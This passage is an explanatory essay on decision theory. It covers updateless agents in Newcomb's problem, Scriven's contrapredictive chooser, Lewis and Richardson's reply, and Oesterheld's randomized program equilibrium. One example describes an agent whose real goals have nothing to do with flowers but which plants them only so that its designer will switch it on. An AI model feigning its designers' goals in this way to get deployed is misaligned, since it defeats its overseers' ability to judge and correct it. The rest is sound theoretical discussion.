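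At stage 14, the agent hasn't computed the forecast, so it can still expect the forecast to match whatever policy it picks. This makes a policy of one-boxing look far better. The predictor has time to repeat the agent's first 14 stages, so it finds the policy and fills the box. By the last stage, the agent knows that the box is full, but its policy is still to take only one box.

The best policy depends on how the predictor uses its probabilities. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95 per cent confident of one-boxing, the agent does best by one-boxing with a probability just above 0.95. The agent still gets the million, plus the thousand nearly one time in twenty, which adds about 50 dollars on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, the agent should always one-box.

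To get the early probabilities, Demski has the agent face a sequence of similar problems and occasionally try a policy at random, so that it learns what each policy tends to earn. This also solves the five-and-ten problem, because an agent that sometimes takes the 10 cannot keep believing that the 10 is worthless.

### Too early or too late

The agent's choice depends on f. If the agent in the example chose its policy at stage 2,000, it might already know the forecast and would then choose to take both boxes. If it chose at stage 2, it would not know the forecast, but it would know so little else that its probabilities could favour almost any policy. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it does not specify where to stop. The method's guarantees hold only as n grows without limit, and the more slowly f grows, the longer the agent takes to reach sensible policies.

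The trade-off is easier to see in the case where an updateless agent pays 10 dollars after a coin flip. The coin can be replaced with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even. At stage f(n), the agent cannot yet compute the digit, so it adopts a policy of paying. If the fact is simpler, such as whether 91 is prime, the agent has to choose its policy earlier, while it still treats the question as open. To pay when the question is whether 7 is odd, it would need to choose at a stage when it took seriously the possibility that 7 is even, and its other beliefs at that stage would probably be no more reliable.

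In another of Demski's examples, someone designs an agent to plant flowers but gives it goals that have nothing to do with flowers. The designer reads the code and switches the agent on only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting to never existing. It will choose to plant if it has not worked out that it exists when it picks its policy. But if its programmers gave it facts about itself or sensor data from the start, it already knows that it exists and has no reason to plant. So whether the method works depends on what the programmers gave the agent at the start as well as on f.

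Troll Bridge seems to defeat the method altogether, although Demski had not checked the argument in detail. Choosing early can delay finding the bad proof that crossing is dangerous. But f must keep growing for the agent to learn anything, so the early stage eventually finds the proof too, and from then on the agent wades instead of crossing the bridge.

In comments on the post, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the very start and commit as soon as it found one. Demski replied that its beliefs then would not be good enough to recognise them. Years later, Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage, in which the agent would use its state at f(f(n)) to decide how to use its state at f(n), and then use that state to decide how to use the final one. If f is the logarithm and n is a million, f(f(n)) is around stage 3, though Ngo said that n might have to be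 large.

The decision theorist Martín Soto answered that extra stages give more protection against learning the wrong thing too soon, but also give more power to a very early stage that may choose foolishly. He held that no general method can avoid this tradeoff, because an agent's beliefs are too crude when it has taken in too little information, and it knows the forecast too soon when it has taken in too much. To stop at the right point, the agent would have to know in advance which information to use, and it usually couldn't find that out without looking at the information. Demski answered Ngo that it would be better to follow human intuitions about what to ignore.

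### What updatelessness leaves unsettled

Soto develops the argument in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). An agent that lets its later acts depend on information can respond well to it, but others may exploit that dependence, as the human who writes 9 does. The agent can prevent this by not letting its acts depend on the information, but it may then respond badly. Which is better depends on what the agent believes before it has the information, so two updateless agents with different initial beliefs may adopt policies that clash.

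Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to fear information, because learning something does not oblige it to act as though only the world it is in mattered. Soto agreed that such an agent need not stay ignorant, but argued that it has to decide in advance how its acts will depend on what it learns, and that no rule for doing this works for every set of starting beliefs.

The number game shows what is at stake. Suppose the agent can commit itself to writing 5 whatever it foresees the human doing. If the human can work this out and adapts, he writes 5 and the agent gets 5 dollars. If he writes 9 regardless, the agent gets nothing, whereas by giving way it would have got 1. With a probability q that the human adapts, committing is worth 5 × q dollars. Giving way is worth 1 dollar if the human takes advantage of it. The agent should therefore commit when q is above 0.2. (This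 sum is neither Soto's nor Soares and Fallenstein's.)

The agent could simulate this human to find out whether he adapts. But if it then gives way to people who do not adapt, people who understand this will have a reason not to adapt. So it has to rely on an estimate of q made before it runs the simulation. If two agents meet and each is confident that the other will adapt, both may commit to writing 9 and get nothing. Being updateless doesn't help them, because each is already following the policy that looked best at the start.

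Soto's complaint is about which prior the agent should start from. This difficulty is hard to see in Newcomb's problem because the rules are public and the predictor has no interests of its own. Any reasonable prior favours one-boxing once the agent accepts that the predictor will foresee its policy. The 2025 theorems of Demski and colleagues about trusting one's later self do not remove the difficulty, because they take the agent's prior as given.

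### A chooser that defies the forecast

Slepnev's fast chooser ends up doing what the predictor forecast. It could just as easily do the opposite. Let Q be any program that takes another program's code and forecasts whether it will take one box or both. We can then write a program D that contains a copy of Q:

```
D():
    forecast = Q(D)
    if forecast is "one box", return "both boxes"
    otherwise, return "one box"
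```

D does the opposite of what Q forecasts: it takes both boxes if Q forecasts one, and one box if Q forecasts both. If Q runs forever, it makes no forecast. So Q cannot be right about D, and since Q could be any program, no predictor is right about every program. This is a diagonal argument, like the one Alan Turing used in 1936 to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Slepnev's repair for spurious proofs applies the same method to an agent's own axioms, by having the agent take any act it has proved it will not take.

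D, which does the opposite of what Q forecasts, gets 1,001,000 dollars if Q forecasts one-boxing and nothing if Q forecasts two-boxing. Q will be wrong either way, so a predictor designed to minimize the payout can forecast two-boxing. D then gets less than a chooser that always takes both boxes, which gets 1,000 dollars.

The philosopher Michael Scriven had used the same idea in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) against the claim that human behaviour is predictable in principle. The paper begins with predictions that defeat themselves. For example, an insurer refuses to cover a driver because it expects another accident, and the driver then takes more care. Nobody has to announce such a prediction, as long as the person it concerns can infer it.

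Scriven calls someone *contrapredictive* if proving the predictor wrong matters more to her than any difference between her options. In Newcomb's problem, she would have to value this at more than 1,000 dollars, because she gives up that much if she takes only the opaque box when it is empty. If she tossed a coin, the predictor would still be right half the time. She does better to work out the prediction and make the other choice. Scriven's proof assumes that she is rational and contrapredictive, knows what information the predictor has, and can calculate what it implies before she must choose. If the information implied that she would take one box, she would know this and take both. So the information either implies nothing about her choice or implies something false.

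Someone could still explain the chooser's decision afterwards, and Scriven took determinism to mean that events can be explained, not that they can be predicted. He therefore did not conclude that her decision has no cause. He also considered a second predictor who knows that she will defy the first. With n options she can falsify up to n − 1 different predictions at once, so she can defy both predictors if she has at least three options. If she has only two, she cannot defy both when they disagree.

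### Who has time to compute whom

Replying to Scriven in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis, who later defended two-boxing, and Jane Shelby Richardson argue that his proof has a hidden premise. The predictor's failure is significant only if the predictor has enough computing power to finish its calculation, and the chooser can defy the prediction only if she has enough to finish repeating that calculation. Scriven assumes that both can be true at once. But the predictor has to predict the chooser's calculation, and she has to repeat the predictor's, so the more either one calculates, the more computing power the other needs.

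Suppose the predictor and the chooser each need at least ten more computing steps than the other has in order to simulate the other. If the predictor has 1,000 steps, the chooser needs 1,010 to compute the prediction and defy it. To predict a chooser with 1,010 steps, the predictor needs 1,020. No pair of numbers lets both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the chooser never learns the prediction, and it comes true. If only the chooser finishes, the predictor has to guess, and a wrong guess shows only that it needed a faster computer.

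They trace the mistake to an ambiguity in the claim that both the predictor and the chooser can in principle do enough calculation. For any given chooser, some predictor could do enough, and for any given predictor, some chooser could, but it does not follow that both could do enough against each other. The programs above are an example. A slower but more powerful predictor can run D and see what it does, as long as Q gives an answer, but that predictor will in turn be wrong about a program that contains a copy of it.

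The predictor gains nothing by making a prediction and then reversing it, because the chooser repeats the whole calculation, including the reversal. Imagining a chooser with no limit on how much she can calculate doesn't help Scriven either, because the predictor can be unlimited too. Then, unless the hidden premise is true after all, each waits for the other and neither ever finishes. Lewis and Richardson do not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

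Their reply succeeds against the claim that some people are unpredictable by anyone, but not against Scriven's weaker point that for any given predictor, there is someone it can't predict. Scriven compared his result with Gödel's theorem, under which a stronger system of axioms can prove more but always leaves something else unproved.

Defying a prediction does not require free will or even a mind. *Self Prediction*, an encyclopedia article, points out that a simple machine can do it, such as a lamp that turns green when someone types "red" and red when someone types "green". The article suggests that the predictor could prevent this by making its prediction in a dungeon or on a distant planet, where it cannot tell the person in time. That would stop the lamp, which has to wait for someone to type the prediction, but not Slepnev's chooser, which can calculate the prediction itself.

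Newcomb's predictor needs a good record only with the choosers it meets. But a chooser who has enough computing power to work out the prediction, and wants to defy it, should not expect that record to hold for her.

### Two agents that simulate each other

Lewis and Richardson's problem of two calculators that never finish arises in practice when programs play games against each other. Suppose Alice and Sue, the embezzlers, each send a program to decide whether to cancel the other's 1,000,000 dollars and take 1,000. Each program can read the other's code. Alice wants her program to cooperate, which means not cancelling, if and only if Sue's does, so her program runs Sue's to find out. Sue's program does the same and runs Alice's, which runs Sue's again, and neither program ever returns an answer.

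FairBot avoids this regress by searching for a proof, but that is slow, and some programmers rely on cruder tests. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which many programs cooperated if the other's code contained text that, by itself, meant cooperation. He adds that this does not quite make sense if you think hard about it. An opponent could include the text and then cancel its effect. But Filan thinks such tricks can be better than nothing for a program that cannot do much computation on the other's code.

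Oesterheld's own remedy, from *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), is for the program to stop at random. With a small probability, say 1 per cent, Alice's program cooperates without simulating Sue's. Otherwise it simulates Sue's program playing against Alice's and copies what Sue's does. If Sue's program works the same way, the chain of simulations ends when one of the simulated programs cooperates at random. The program simulating it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both programs are certain to cooperate.

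The chain has 100 links on average and exceeds 1,000 links about once in 23,000 games. Each link needs its own random draw. If identical programs with identical inputs always drew the same number, the chain would either stop at the first program or never stop.

The protection costs little. If Sue always cancels, Alice's program cooperates with her by mistake once in a hundred games, which costs Alice 10 dollars on average. Sue gains little from cancelling, since she can expect

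0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 dollars,

compared with 1,000,000 if she had sent a program like Alice's. (The figures apply Oesterheld's rule to Neal's embezzlers.)

The same rule could end the regress in Newcomb's problem when the chooser and the predictor simulate each other. The predictor runs the chooser's program and forecasts whatever it returns. The chooser's program takes one box without looking 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise runs the predictor. If it then does what the predictor forecast, the chain ends in one-boxing, every earlier link repeats it, and the chooser gets 1,000,000 dollars. But if it treats the forecast as fixed, it takes both boxes whenever it has looked. The predictor then fills the box only when its simulated chooser happens to stop without looking, and the real chooser can expect

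0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 10,990 dollars.
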